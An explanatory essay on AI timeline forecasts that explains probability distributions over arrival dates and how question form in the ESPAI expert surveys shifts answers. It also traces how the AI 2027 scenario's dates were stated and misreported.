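# Asking forecasters when advanced AI will arrive: how the form of the question shapes the answer

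## What does it mean to have a probability distribution over the date AI arrives?

Much of the evidence about when advanced AI will arrive comes from asking people. Forecasts of when it will arrive are called AI timelines, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) lists surveys of AI experts going back to 2009. The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents and the 2024 round had 1,580 (AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). The Forecasting Research Institute runs another repeated survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

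Some surveyors ask for probabilities and others for dates. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), warns that experts' answers change substantially with how the question is framed. In ESPAI's 2023 round, two ways of asking for the same forecast gave answers that differed by a factor of two in years. It is easier to see why that is odd if we know what a forecaster's full answer would look like.

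### What counts as arrival

The arrival date is the date on which AI first meets a defined milestone. ESPAI has two milestones for AI that outperforms people across the board.

The first is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defines as arriving "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second, full automation of labor (FAOL), arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Both also include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so for FAOL it is enough that somebody could build the machines.

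The date can shift by many years depending on whether the question asks when AI could do the work or when it actually does it. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander puts a 50% chance on a gap of less than ten years between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them, and so 50% on a longer gap.

Respondents put FAOL decades later than HLMI, although the two sound almost like the same event. Grace and colleagues point out that an occupation is either a complex task or a bundle of tasks, so reaching HLMI should mean that FAOL has already arrived or is close. Yet in the 2023 round the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL. For the answers AI Impacts collected in December 2024, the years were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report.

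Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap, but they note two differences between the questions besides the definitions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption, and the FAOL respondents first had to think about the automation of particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. A forecast that gives a year without specifying the milestone is therefore close to useless to a reader.

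### One forecaster's view, in full

Take an invented forecaster, Ruth, who writes down her view of HLMI in January 2027. She gives 10% to arrival by the end of 2028, 25% to 2029–2032, 25% to 2033–2040, 15% to 2041–2060, 10% to 2061–2100, and 15% to HLMI never arriving. Within each period she spreads the probability evenly. (Giving nothing to the years after 2100 is a bit artificial, but it keeps the arithmetic short.)

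| Period | Probability of arrival in the period | Probability per year | Cumulative probability at the end | Yearly hazard, first to last year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027–2028 | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5.0% to 5.3% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 6.25% | 35% | 6.9% to 8.8% |
| 2033–2040 | 25% | 3.125% | 60% | 4.8% to 7.2% |
| 2041–2060 | 15% | 0.75% | 75% | 1.9% to 2.9% |
| 2061–2100 | 10% | 0.25% | 85% | 1.0% to 1.6% |
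| Never | 15% | none | stays at 85% | 0% after 2100 |

The cumulative probability, F(t), is the probability that AI has met the milestone by date t. Plotting F(t) against t gives the cumulative curve. Ruth's curve starts at zero in January 2027, rises steeply until the end of 2032, then rises more slowly and stays at 85% after 2100. A cumulative curve can stay level but can't fall, because an event that has happened by 2035 has also happened by 2040. Most textbook curves end at 100%, but Ruth's ends at 85% because she assigns a 15% probability to AI never meeting the milestone.

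Her curve is a straight line between the rows of the table, so F at the end of 2030 is 10% plus two years at 6.25% per year, or 22.5%. "By 2030" means by the end of 2030 throughout. Someone who took it to mean by the start of that year would read off 16.25%, so a small ambiguity in a question can change the answer by several percentage points where the curve is steep.

The probability that HLMI arrives in a given year is the amount by which F rises during that year. It is highest from 2029 to 2032, at 6.25% per year, so those four years are tied as the mode, the most likely single year. The mode is a weak guide to what Ruth expects, because she thinks it 65% likely that HLMI will not have arrived by the end of 2032.

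Quantiles come from reading the curve in the other direction, from a probability to a date. The p quantile, Q(p), is the earliest date at which F(t) reaches p. Ruth's 10% quantile is the end of 2028, her 25% quantile falls in 2031, and her 75% quantile is the end of 2060. The 50% quantile is the median. Her curve is at 47.5% at the end of 2036 and 50.6% a year later, so her median falls in October 2037. She has no 90% quantile because her curve never reaches 90%.

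Published forecasts often use "median" in two senses at once. In a LEAP survey that opened in April 2026, forecasters predicted when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave a 50% probability of 2030 or earlier. Here 2030 is the median of a distribution over dates, while the "median expert" is the one in the middle when the experts are ranked by their answers. Members of a panel can agree closely on a median year even if each of them is very unsure of the date.

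Ruth's distribution has no mean, or probability-weighted average date, because "never" has no date to put into the average. An analyst could substitute some far-off year, but the result depends heavily on which year they choose. Using 2200 gives a mean in 2065, and using 3000 gives one in 2185. If we assume that HLMI does arrive, Ruth's mean is 2041, and her median moves earlier, to 2035.

A planner needs to know the shape of the distribution as well as its median, because the median does not show how much probability lies at either end. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that the chance that AI arrives soon calls for immediate defensive hedging, while the chance that it arrives much later calls for different preparations. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, but according to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with him, he cannot rule out arrival within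 nine months.

### The hazard, and what waiting does to a forecast

The hazard is the probability of arrival in a period, given that arrival has not happened before it. The idea is standard in reliability engineering, where engineers want the failure rate of a part that has lasted until now. The part of the probability that is still outstanding, 1 − F(t), is what NIST, the American standards institute, calls the survival function in its statistics handbook. Writing F(n) for the cumulative probability at the end of year n, the hazard in that year is

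h(n) = [F(n) − F(n−1)] / [1 − F(n−1)]

At the start of 2029, 90% of Ruth's probability remains, so the 6.25% she gives to that year makes a hazard of 6.25/90, or 6.9%. By the start of 2032 only 71.25% remains, so the same 6.25% makes a hazard of 8.8%. Her hazard therefore rises from 2029 to 2032 even though she gives each of those four years the same probability. Probability and hazard can even rank years in opposite order. Ruth gives 2040 half the probability she gives 2029, but the hazard is slightly higher in 2040 because much less of her probability remains by then.

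Multiplying the yearly chances of non-arrival leads back to the cumulative curve:

1 − F(n) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n))

where year 1 is 2027. For the first two years that is 0.95 × 0.947, or 0.90, which matches the 10% in the table. The formula also has a consequence that is easy to miss. A hazard that stays constant, even at 1% a year, drives the product to zero in the long run, so a forecaster who believes in such a hazard has committed herself to eventual arrival. Anyone who gives real weight to "never" has to think that the hazard dwindles towards zero, as Ruth's does.

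Hazards also show how a forecast should change as time passes without HLMI. Suppose 2032 ends without HLMI and Ruth has learned nothing else relevant. She removes the 35% she had put on arrival by then and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.65. "Never" rises from 15% to 23%, and her median moves from 2037 to the end of 2050. Both medians come from the forecast she wrote down in January 2027, though the shift could look like a change of mind to someone else.

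### Turning one kind of answer into another

Wolfram's software documentation *Statistical Distribution Functions* lists densities, cumulative functions, their inverses and hazard functions as alternative ways of describing the same distribution. Survey questions about arrival dates differ in which of these descriptions they use.

In a fixed-years, or "by date", question, the surveyor names a year and the respondent gives the probability of arrival by then. In a fixed-probabilities question, the surveyor names a probability, usually 10%, 50% or 90%, and the respondent gives the year by which the cumulative probability reaches it. Both produce points on the cumulative curve, and they differ only in which coordinate the respondent supplies. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, shows this by plotting the raw ESPAI answers about a single milestone.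 The fixed-probabilities answers fall on three horizontal lines and the fixed-years answers on three vertical ones.

Respondents to an interval question give the probability that AI will arrive within a stated year or period, while respondents to a single-date question name one year of arrival without attaching a probability to it.

Here is how Ruth would answer each. The horizons of 10, 20 and 40 years are those that ESPAI's 2023 round used for HLMI.

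| Form of question | What the surveyor supplies | What Ruth answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed-years | within 10, 20 and 40 years | 47.5%, 64.5%, 76.5% |
| Fixed-probabilities | 10%, 50%, 90% | 2 years, 10.8 years, never |
| Interval | 2037–2046 | 17% |
| Single-date | nothing but the milestone | one year |

Converting between the first three forms takes only addition and subtraction. Her interval answer is her 20-year figure minus her 10-year figure, or 64.5% − 47.5% = 17%. Adding up her answers for every period from the beginning gives the cumulative curve, which can be used to find the date for any probability it reaches.

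In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives a 25% chance of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Subtracting each figure from the next puts 25% on the seven years 2028–2034, an average of about 3.6% a year, and 25% on the eleven years 2035–2045, about 2.3% a year. Dividing a period's probability by the probability remaining at its start gives the hazard, which is the chance of arrival in that period if the milestone has not arrived earlier. For 2035–2045 that is 25% divided by 50%, or an even chance.

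Conversion also exposes contradictions. If Ruth gave 60% for arrival within ten years and then named 2045 as the year by which the probability reaches 50%, her cumulative curve would have to fall between 2036 and 2045, which is impossible. A consistent forecaster would never give both answers, but the factor of two in ESPAI is a reason to doubt that actual respondents are consistent in this sense.

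A few answers fix only a few points on a respondent's probability curve, even if the respondent is perfectly consistent. An analyst who has only Ruth's three fixed-years answers can tell that her median falls after the end of 2036 (47.5%) and no later than the end of 2046 (64.5%). To narrow that ten-year range, the analyst has to assume a shape for the curve between those dates. Grace and colleagues do this by fitting a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each respondent's three year-probability pairs.

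A single date gives far less information than any of these. Ruth could honestly say 2030, since no year is more likely, or 2037, her median. If she takes the question to assume that HLMI arrives at some point, she could also say 2035, her median on that assumption, or 2041, her mean. A listener who hears only the year can't tell which of these it is, and so can't place it on the cumulative curve. Even a year labelled "median" gives just one point on the curve, and another forecaster with a median of 2037 might have put nearly all of their probability on 2036–2038. Adamczewski advises people who summarise ESPAI to avoid quoting the 50% year alone and to give two points on the curve, at 20% and 80%. For Ruth those are August 2030 and the end of 2080.

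## What does a forecaster mean by naming a single year?

Ruth, the invented forecaster, can answer the question "When will HLMI arrive?" with 2030, 2035 or 2037 without changing any of her beliefs.

| Ruth's reply | What the year is | Chance of arrival in that very year | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | one of her four likeliest years | 6.25% | 22.5% |
| 2035 | her median if HLMI arrives at all | 3.1% | 44.4% |
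| 2037 | her median | 3.1% | 50.6% |

The best year for her to name depends on its purpose. If she wants the best chance of naming the exact year, she should say 2030, which she considers twice as likely as 2037. She should also say 2030 if an answer within two years counts as correct, because she puts 30% on 2028–2032 and only about 16% on 2035–2039. If she wants a year that is as likely to be too early as too late, she should say 2037. But a question that begins with "when" arguably assumes that HLMI will arrive, and on that assumption she should say 2035 instead.

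A listener who takes Ruth's "2030" for a median will think she gives an even chance that advanced AI will arrive by then, which is more than twice the probability she actually gives it.

### Single years in earlier work

Most of the early evidence on AI timelines consists of answers like these. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), the AI researcher Donald Michie reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. They estimated how long computers would take to show adult human-level intelligence, choosing from 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years. Few chose 5 or 10 years, and the rest split roughly evenly among the other three options.

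Michie's respondents did not attach a probability to their choice. Someone who picked 50 years may have meant that advanced AI had an even chance of arriving by 2023, that it was almost certain to arrive by then, or only that 20 years seemed too short. We can find the median answer, but not how likely the person who gave it thought AI was to arrive by that date.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala faced a harder version of this problem in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) because they worked from statements that had already been published. Of 257 statements about the future of AI, 95 contained a usable date, and they reduced each of these to a single year. If a forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, they used that year. If the forecaster gave a range, they used its midpoint, and they left a bare date as it was. More than a third of the resulting dates were 15 to 25 years after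 the prediction, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'.

These rules are sensible, but they can't recover what the forecaster left out. If Ruth had published only the range from her 20% point to her 80% point, August 2030 to the end of 2080, the midpoint rule would have given 2055, eighteen years after her median. A single date is even harder to interpret, because it could be the writer's most likely year, their median, or a year by which they felt almost sure advanced AI would have arrived. So the cluster at 15 to 25 years describes the dates people publish, which may or may not be their medians.

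### Which year was 2027?

The best-known recent confusion of this kind concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, AI agents become good enough at coding to speed up AI research. Through the resulting feedback loop, or intelligence explosion, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

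Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing. His co-author Eli Lifland confirmed this in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). By publication the median had moved to 2028, and another co-author, Scott Alexander, reported this change on launch day in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He wrote that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander's own median was later than Kokotajlo's, and he suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. The first footnote of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* also describes the scenario as roughly the team's mode and puts their median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) somewhat later.

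So at publication 2027 was the lead author's likeliest year and nobody's stated median for AGI. Lifland's median for AGI was 2031.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published alongside the scenario, estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an earlier milestone that covers coding but not the choice of research directions. Three of its four model runs had a median of 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic then adjusted for factors the models left out, such as geopolitics, which moved their medians to 2030 and 2028 respectively. Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2026 to beyond 2050. Three forecasters from the firm FutureSearch had a combined median of 2033.

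A careful team's story can reach events earlier than the team's own median dates, partly because a story follows one course of events. Suppose a project has two stages, and each independently takes one year with probability 60% or six years with probability 40%. The most likely single course of events is that both stages go fast, which has a 36% chance and finishes the project in two years. But at least one stage goes slowly with probability 64%, and the median for the whole project is seven years. Seven years is also the most likely duration, because two courses of events lead to it (fast then slow, and slow then fast). "Our most likely scenario" and "our most likely year" can therefore refer to different dates, and both can differ from the median.

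### How readers took the title

Many people read the title as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. When Kokotajlo and Lifland published a new model with later dates at the end of 2025, several newspapers reported that they had pushed back the date of doom. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, sorts the mistakes into three kinds:

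- The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had been confident about 2027.
- Several papers, among them the Guardian and the Independent, compared the old likeliest year with the date that the new model gives when every parameter is at its median. The Washington Post also compared it with Kokotajlo's new medians.
- Several papers attributed the date displayed by default on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although it came from Lifland's parameters.

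The second mistake involves another kind of single year, the one a model gives when it is run once with every parameter set to its median. That year is not, in general, the median arrival date. In the two-stage project, each stage has a median of one year, so this run finishes in two years, but the median over many simulated runs is seven years.

Mixing the statistics makes Kokotajlo's forecast seem to have moved about a year more than it did. The authors treat a year without a month as the middle of that year, so his AGI median was mid-2028 in April 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026, a move of about two and a half years. A reader who starts from the 2027 in the title instead gets about three and a half. The newspapers were right about the direction, since the authors had moved to later dates, Lifland by about three and a half years.

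The authors responded by publishing the history of their medians, adding a paragraph on their uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and making Kokotajlo's parameters the default on the website. They also conceded that they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. This concession seems fair because, although the caveats were there from the first day, the explanation of the year in the title was in a footnote.

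### The dates since then

The two authors' medians have moved both earlier and later since the scenario came out. The medians refer to different milestones, so the rows of this table are not all comparable. The project uses "AGI" and "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI) to mean AI that can match or beat the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. A superhuman AI researcher is an earlier milestone, roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

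| When stated | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Before the November 2026 update | superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher, if nobody deliberately slows progress | likely in 2027 | 2027 |

The move back towards earlier dates began in the spring. Kokotajlo moved his median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had shortened only slightly.

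The large change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027. Their main reason was a report by METR, a research non-profit that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take that to mean a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

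Outsiders can't check much of this. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, saying it was proprietary. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

For the superhuman AI researcher, the old confusion between mode and median largely disappears, because if a forecaster puts more than half of her probability on one year, that year is both her most likely year and her median. The confusion remains for TED-AI. The authors give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, so an author at the bottom of that range has a median later than 2027.

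The 2027 date for the AI researcher also assumes that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development, though the authors urge companies and governments to do so. It is therefore a conditional median, like Ruth's 2035. If they think a slowdown has a real chance, their unconditional date should be later. The post's title, which is that the intelligence explosion looks like happening "in 2027 After All", omits this condition.

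In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. Two forecasters who put that chance at 52% and 48% barely disagree, but the first one's median is in 2027 and the second one's is later.

### One year or a range?

The obvious reason to name a single year is that people can remember and repeat it. Most conversations about AI don't leave room for a probability distribution, and a reply like "somewhere between 2030 and 2080" can sound like a refusal to answer.

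A better argument for naming a year applies to scenarios and plans, which need dates because their parts have to fit together. A writer who has to say which chips, which government and which AI systems exist at a given time will notice problems that a vaguer writer would miss. Lifland defends the scenario in roughly this way on AXRP, saying that a vague story is more likely to be true but a specific one is worth working through even if it is unlikely. Dates also let people compare the scenario with later events. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's estimate put the acceleration from AI five months ahead of the scenario, which they could do only because they had committed to a schedule.

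That is a good reason to write a dated scenario, but the date can still be a poor summary of what its author believes. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues against giving single years, using Kokotajlo's own probability curve for the arrival of TED-AI as his example. The curve peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord thinks almost everyone who heard "four years" would take it to mean something like three to five. He suggests that a policymaker who understood the whole curve would conclude that Kokotajlo had no idea when TED-AI would arrive. He considers this a better summary than "four years", although it understates how much information the curve contains.

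Ord's example also shows that the most likely date depends on the length of the periods being compared. Divided into American presidential terms, the same curve gives 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. The most likely year, 2028, falls in the current term, but the most likely term is the next one, partly because the current term was already well under way. The median date doesn't change with how the calendar is divided.

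Ord also worries that naming a year could damage forecasters' reputations. He thinks most people treat the year as the date after which they may complain that nothing has happened, rather than as a median, as academics may hope. If nothing has happened by the end of 2027, he expects some people to dismiss the forecasters, including those who always thought a later date was more likely.

For survey reports, the two points that Adamczewski recommends answer the same objection. His combined curve for the automation of all tasks or all occupations reaches 50% in 2073. Instead of giving that year, his very short summary says that the surveyed experts think automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. This adds only one date and states the probabilities. Without them, a reader could easily take 2048 and 2103 for firm limits, though 40% of the probability lies outside that range.

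I think the two-point summary is the better default for reporting a belief, though a scenario can still name a year if its author says how likely arrival is by then. Mowshowitz rejects plans that need more time than 2027 allows, and also plans that assume the crucial events happen in 2027 and have no fallback if they come later. Ord applies the same thinking to whether he should write another book, which would need about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps roughly 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He could not have worked out that chance from his median of 2038 alone, and he might have decided not to start the book if he had relied on a headline about 2027.

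## How far apart are the answers to fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions?

In ESPAI's 2023 round, respondents who were asked fixed-probabilities questions put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those asked fixed-years questions put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues weighted the two groups equally to get their headline date of 2047. If AI Impacts had asked only fixed-probabilities questions, the headline would have been 2040, and with only fixed-years questions it would have been 2057.

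The 17-year gap is large compared with other differences in the same data. The combined forecast moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest. If AI Impacts had switched from one form of the question to the other between rounds, readers could have mistaken the effect of the switch for a large change of opinion.

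### How AI Impacts set up the comparison

AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent to one of the two forms. To avoid confusing people, it used the same form for all of a respondent's timing questions.

Each respondent answered for either three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) or three horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years but 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI. Respondents typed their numbers into text fields, as Adamczewski points out, and never saw the curve that analysts later fitted to their answers.

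Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and they may expect AI sooner or later than their colleagues do. That would affect the headline date, but it should affect both halves of the sample about equally, so it can't explain why their answers differ. The halves were also fairly large, with roughly 850 people per form for the HLMI questions (about 1,700 in total) and 390 per form for the FAOL questions (774 in total).

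### The raw answers from 2023

The figures of 17 and 34 years come from fitted and averaged curves, and the fitting and averaging involve choices of their own. Adamczewski published summaries of the answers as respondents typed them, and the gap is there too. These are the answers for HLMI:

| Form | What AI Impacts supplied | Median answer | Middle 70% of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed-probabilities | 10% | 5 years | 2 to 20 years |
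| Fixed-probabilities | 50% | 20 years | 7 to 50 years |
| Fixed-probabilities | 90% | 50 years | 15 to 100 years |
| Fixed-years | within 10 years | 10% | 0% to 50% |
| Fixed-years | within 20 years | 30% | 4% to 75% |
| Fixed-years | within 40 years | 50% | 10% to 95% |

In the half of the sample asked fixed-probabilities questions, the median answers reach 10% after 5 years and 50% after 20. In the half asked fixed-years questions, they reach 10% after 10 years and 50% after 40, twice as long in both cases. Both halves supplied an answer at 20 years, where the median is 50% with fixed probabilities and 30% with fixed years.

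The medians here are 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues report 17 and 34 because they average the respondents' probabilities instead of taking the median. The average fixed-years answer was 34.7% for 20 years and 54.6% for 40 years. A straight line between those two points crosses 50% at about 35 years, close to the published 34.

Answers differed far more among respondents who received the same form than between the two halves. Within the fixed-probabilities half, the middle 70% of answers for the 50% date ran from 7 to 50 years, a factor of about seven. Knowing which form a researcher received therefore helps only a little in predicting their answer. The form matters much more for the group's combined answer, because combining answers largely cancels out individual differences but not a shift that affects everyone in the same direction.

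For FAOL the gap looks smaller at first:

| Form | What AI Impacts supplied | Median answer | Middle 70% of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed-probabilities | 10% | 40 years | 10 to 100 years |
| Fixed-probabilities | 50% | 70 years | 20 to 200 years |
| Fixed-probabilities | 90% | 100 years | 35 to 500 years |
| Fixed-years | within 10 years | 0% | 0% to 10% |
| Fixed-years | within 20 years | 2% | 0% to 30% |
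| Fixed-years | within 50 years | 10% | 0% to 60% |

The median reaches 10% after 40 years in one half and after 50 in the other, a ratio of 1.25, compared with 2 for HLMI. But we can compare the dates only at the 10% level. The fixed-years questions stopped at 50 years, when the median respondent was still at 10%, so they don't show when that respondent would reach 50%.

The gap looks large again if we compare probabilities instead of dates. The fixed-probabilities medians rise from 10% at 40 years to 50% at 70 years, and a straight line between them gives 23% at 50 years. The fixed-years median at 50 years is 10%. I would therefore not conclude from these figures that the effect is weaker for FAOL, especially since people tend to answer in round numbers, and 40 and 50 years are adjacent round numbers.

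Adamczewski's example is the automation of retail sales work. In the fixed-years half, the median probability for 2043 was 50%. In the fixed-probabilities half, about 85% of respondents named 2043 or an earlier year as the date when the probability would reach 50%. The fixed-probabilities half also reached 90% sooner. The median fixed-years respondent gave 90% for 2073, but more than 85% of the fixed-probabilities half had curves that reached 90% before then.

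### Why the medians ought to agree

It is reasonable to compare a median year from one group with a median probability from another, but comparing averages would be misleading. The average fixed-probabilities answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, and for FAOL it was about 784,000 years, because a few people entered enormous numbers. Anyone who compared the averages would conclude that the fixed-probabilities half expects HLMI much later, which is the opposite of what most of its members said.

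Consistent respondents could produce this mismatch. Suppose three people think advanced AI has a 50% chance of arriving within 10, 20 and 3,000 years respectively. Their average is 1,010 years. If the surveyor asks for probabilities instead, the third person answers close to 0% for each horizon, which pulls the average at most a third below that of the other two. An extreme view therefore affects an average of years far more than an average of probabilities.

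Medians don't have this problem. Take any respondent with a consistent cumulative curve F, any horizon t and any probability p. Since Q(p) is the earliest date at which F reaches p,

F(t) ≥ p if and only if Q(p) ≤ t

Ruth, for instance, gives HLMI a 64.5% chance of arriving within 20 years, and her curve reaches 50% after 10.8 years. We can tell from either answer that she thinks HLMI is at least 50% likely within 20 years.

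If a respondent is consistent, their probability for horizon t is at least p exactly when their date for probability p is no later than t. The median probability for t is at least p, and the median date for p is no later than t, exactly when at least half of the respondents meet this condition. (This assumes an odd number of respondents. With an even number, we need a rule for the two middle answers, but that hardly matters in a group of several hundred.) So the median curve is the same whether we build it from probabilities or from dates, as Adamczewski also notes. If the two halves of the sample hold similar views and everyone is consistent, taking medians can't create a gap between their answers.

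We can also use this argument to compare the two halves without fitting a curve. The share of respondents who think there is at least a 50% chance that AI will be able to do retail sales work by 2043 should be about the same in both halves. In the fixed-probabilities half, it is at least 85%. In the fixed-years half, it is at least 50%, because the median answer was 50%, and at most 75%, because a quarter of respondents answered 30% or less. The shares therefore differ by at least 10 percentage points, and by up to 35 if few people answered exactly 50%. With about 390 people on each form, chance would typically produce a difference of around three points.

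This means that at least one respondent in ten, and perhaps one in three, would have answered on the other side of that line if given the other form. We can't tell which respondents these are because nobody answered both forms. The gap could come from most people shifting their answers a little or from a minority shifting theirs a lot.

To measure the difference, a surveyor would have to ask the same people both forms of the question, perhaps some weeks apart. Some researchers will answer a second time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that went back to respondents from ESPAI's 2016 round and matched 49 people's answers across the two. But three years is too long a gap for testing the effect of question form, because people may have good reasons to change their minds about AI in that time.

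### From 2016 to the latest round

AI Impacts tested questions for the survey's first round, in 2016, on workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that both these workers and the AI experts in the survey consistently gave later dates when they answered fixed-years questions. AI Impacts calls the evidence "modest" and says it had not seen the bias elsewhere.

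It also describes the fixed-years curves as a little flatter, which matches the 2023 answers for HLMI. The medians rise from 10% to 50% over 15 years in the fixed-probabilities answers and over 30 years in the fixed-years answers.

The Mechanical Turk result makes it less likely that the gap comes from something specific to AI researchers, such as the way they think about their own field. It doesn't show whether the gap would also appear in questions about other subjects, because both groups were asked about AI-related events.

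In 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues again found that fixed-years questions produced systematically later answers. The 2023 round had far more respondents than the 2016 and 2022 rounds, which had 352 and 738, according to AI Impacts. Three results in the same direction are very unlikely to be a fluke. But AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says that almost all of its questions were identical to those in the earlier two rounds, so if some quirk in the wording contributes to the gap, AI Impacts repeated that too.

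Rounds can still be compared despite the gap, provided that each uses the same mix of question forms. As an extra precaution, Grace and colleagues tested the change from 2022 to 2023 within the fixed-probabilities half alone. Forecasts had moved earlier by more than chance would plausibly explain, both for HLMI (p = .0001) and for FAOL (p = .0052). Raw fixed-years answers are harder to compare over time because "within 20 years" refers to a different calendar year in each round. Even so, the 34-year forecast from the 2023 fixed-years half was three years shorter than the combined forecast from 2022.

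For the round that AI Impacts fielded in December 2024 and published in September 2026, Portfolio gives one 50% year for each milestone. It says respondents estimated the year in which the probability reaches 50%, but only half of respondents did so in the 2023 round. A single combined year can't show whether answers to the two forms still differ by a factor of two. That would be useful to know because the HLMI date moved by five years between 2023 and 2024, less than a third of the 2023 gap between the forms.

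Changing a question's wording does not always change researchers' answers. AI Impacts asked about human extinction and similarly extreme outcomes in four ways, and its *FAQ* reports median answers of 5% for three of the questions and 10% for the other. Grace and colleagues also asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave some respondents a definition with one extra example. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly.

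The form of a question can change answers by much more than ESPAI's factor of two. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), who asked college graduates to estimate existential risks from AI. Those who first saw the odds of other low-probability events gave far lower estimates, and the answers to different versions of the question were nearly six orders of magnitude apart.

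ESPAI also contains a third, indirect estimate of when AI will reach human level. Respondents said how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Extrapolating from those answers gives a median of 19 years. This is closer to the 17 years from the fixed-probabilities half, but it supports that form only weakly, because it covers one area of AI at a time and doesn't account for any acceleration in progress.

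### Tasks or occupations?

An even larger difference appears when AI Impacts asks about occupations instead of tasks. Combined forecasts for FAOL have been more than fifty years later than those for HLMI in every round:

| Round | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL | Gap in years | Time to FAOL divided by time to HLMI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
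| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

(AI Impacts first reported 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 round and later revised it to 2060 after small changes to its code and data cleaning.)

The gap has nearly halved since 2022, but the last column suggests that researchers don't see the two milestones as closer together. They now expect both sooner, and FAOL is still about four times as far away as HLMI. By the same measure, the choice between tasks and occupations has about twice the effect of the choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities.

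The two effects can also add up. In 2023, the median fixed-probabilities respondent gave HLMI a 90% chance of arriving within 50 years, while the median fixed-years respondent gave FAOL a 10% chance over the same period. A journalist could report either figure as AI researchers' estimate of how likely machines are to be able to do all human work within half a century. Adamczewski finds that the HLMI results have received far more coverage, so the public has mostly heard the earlier dates.

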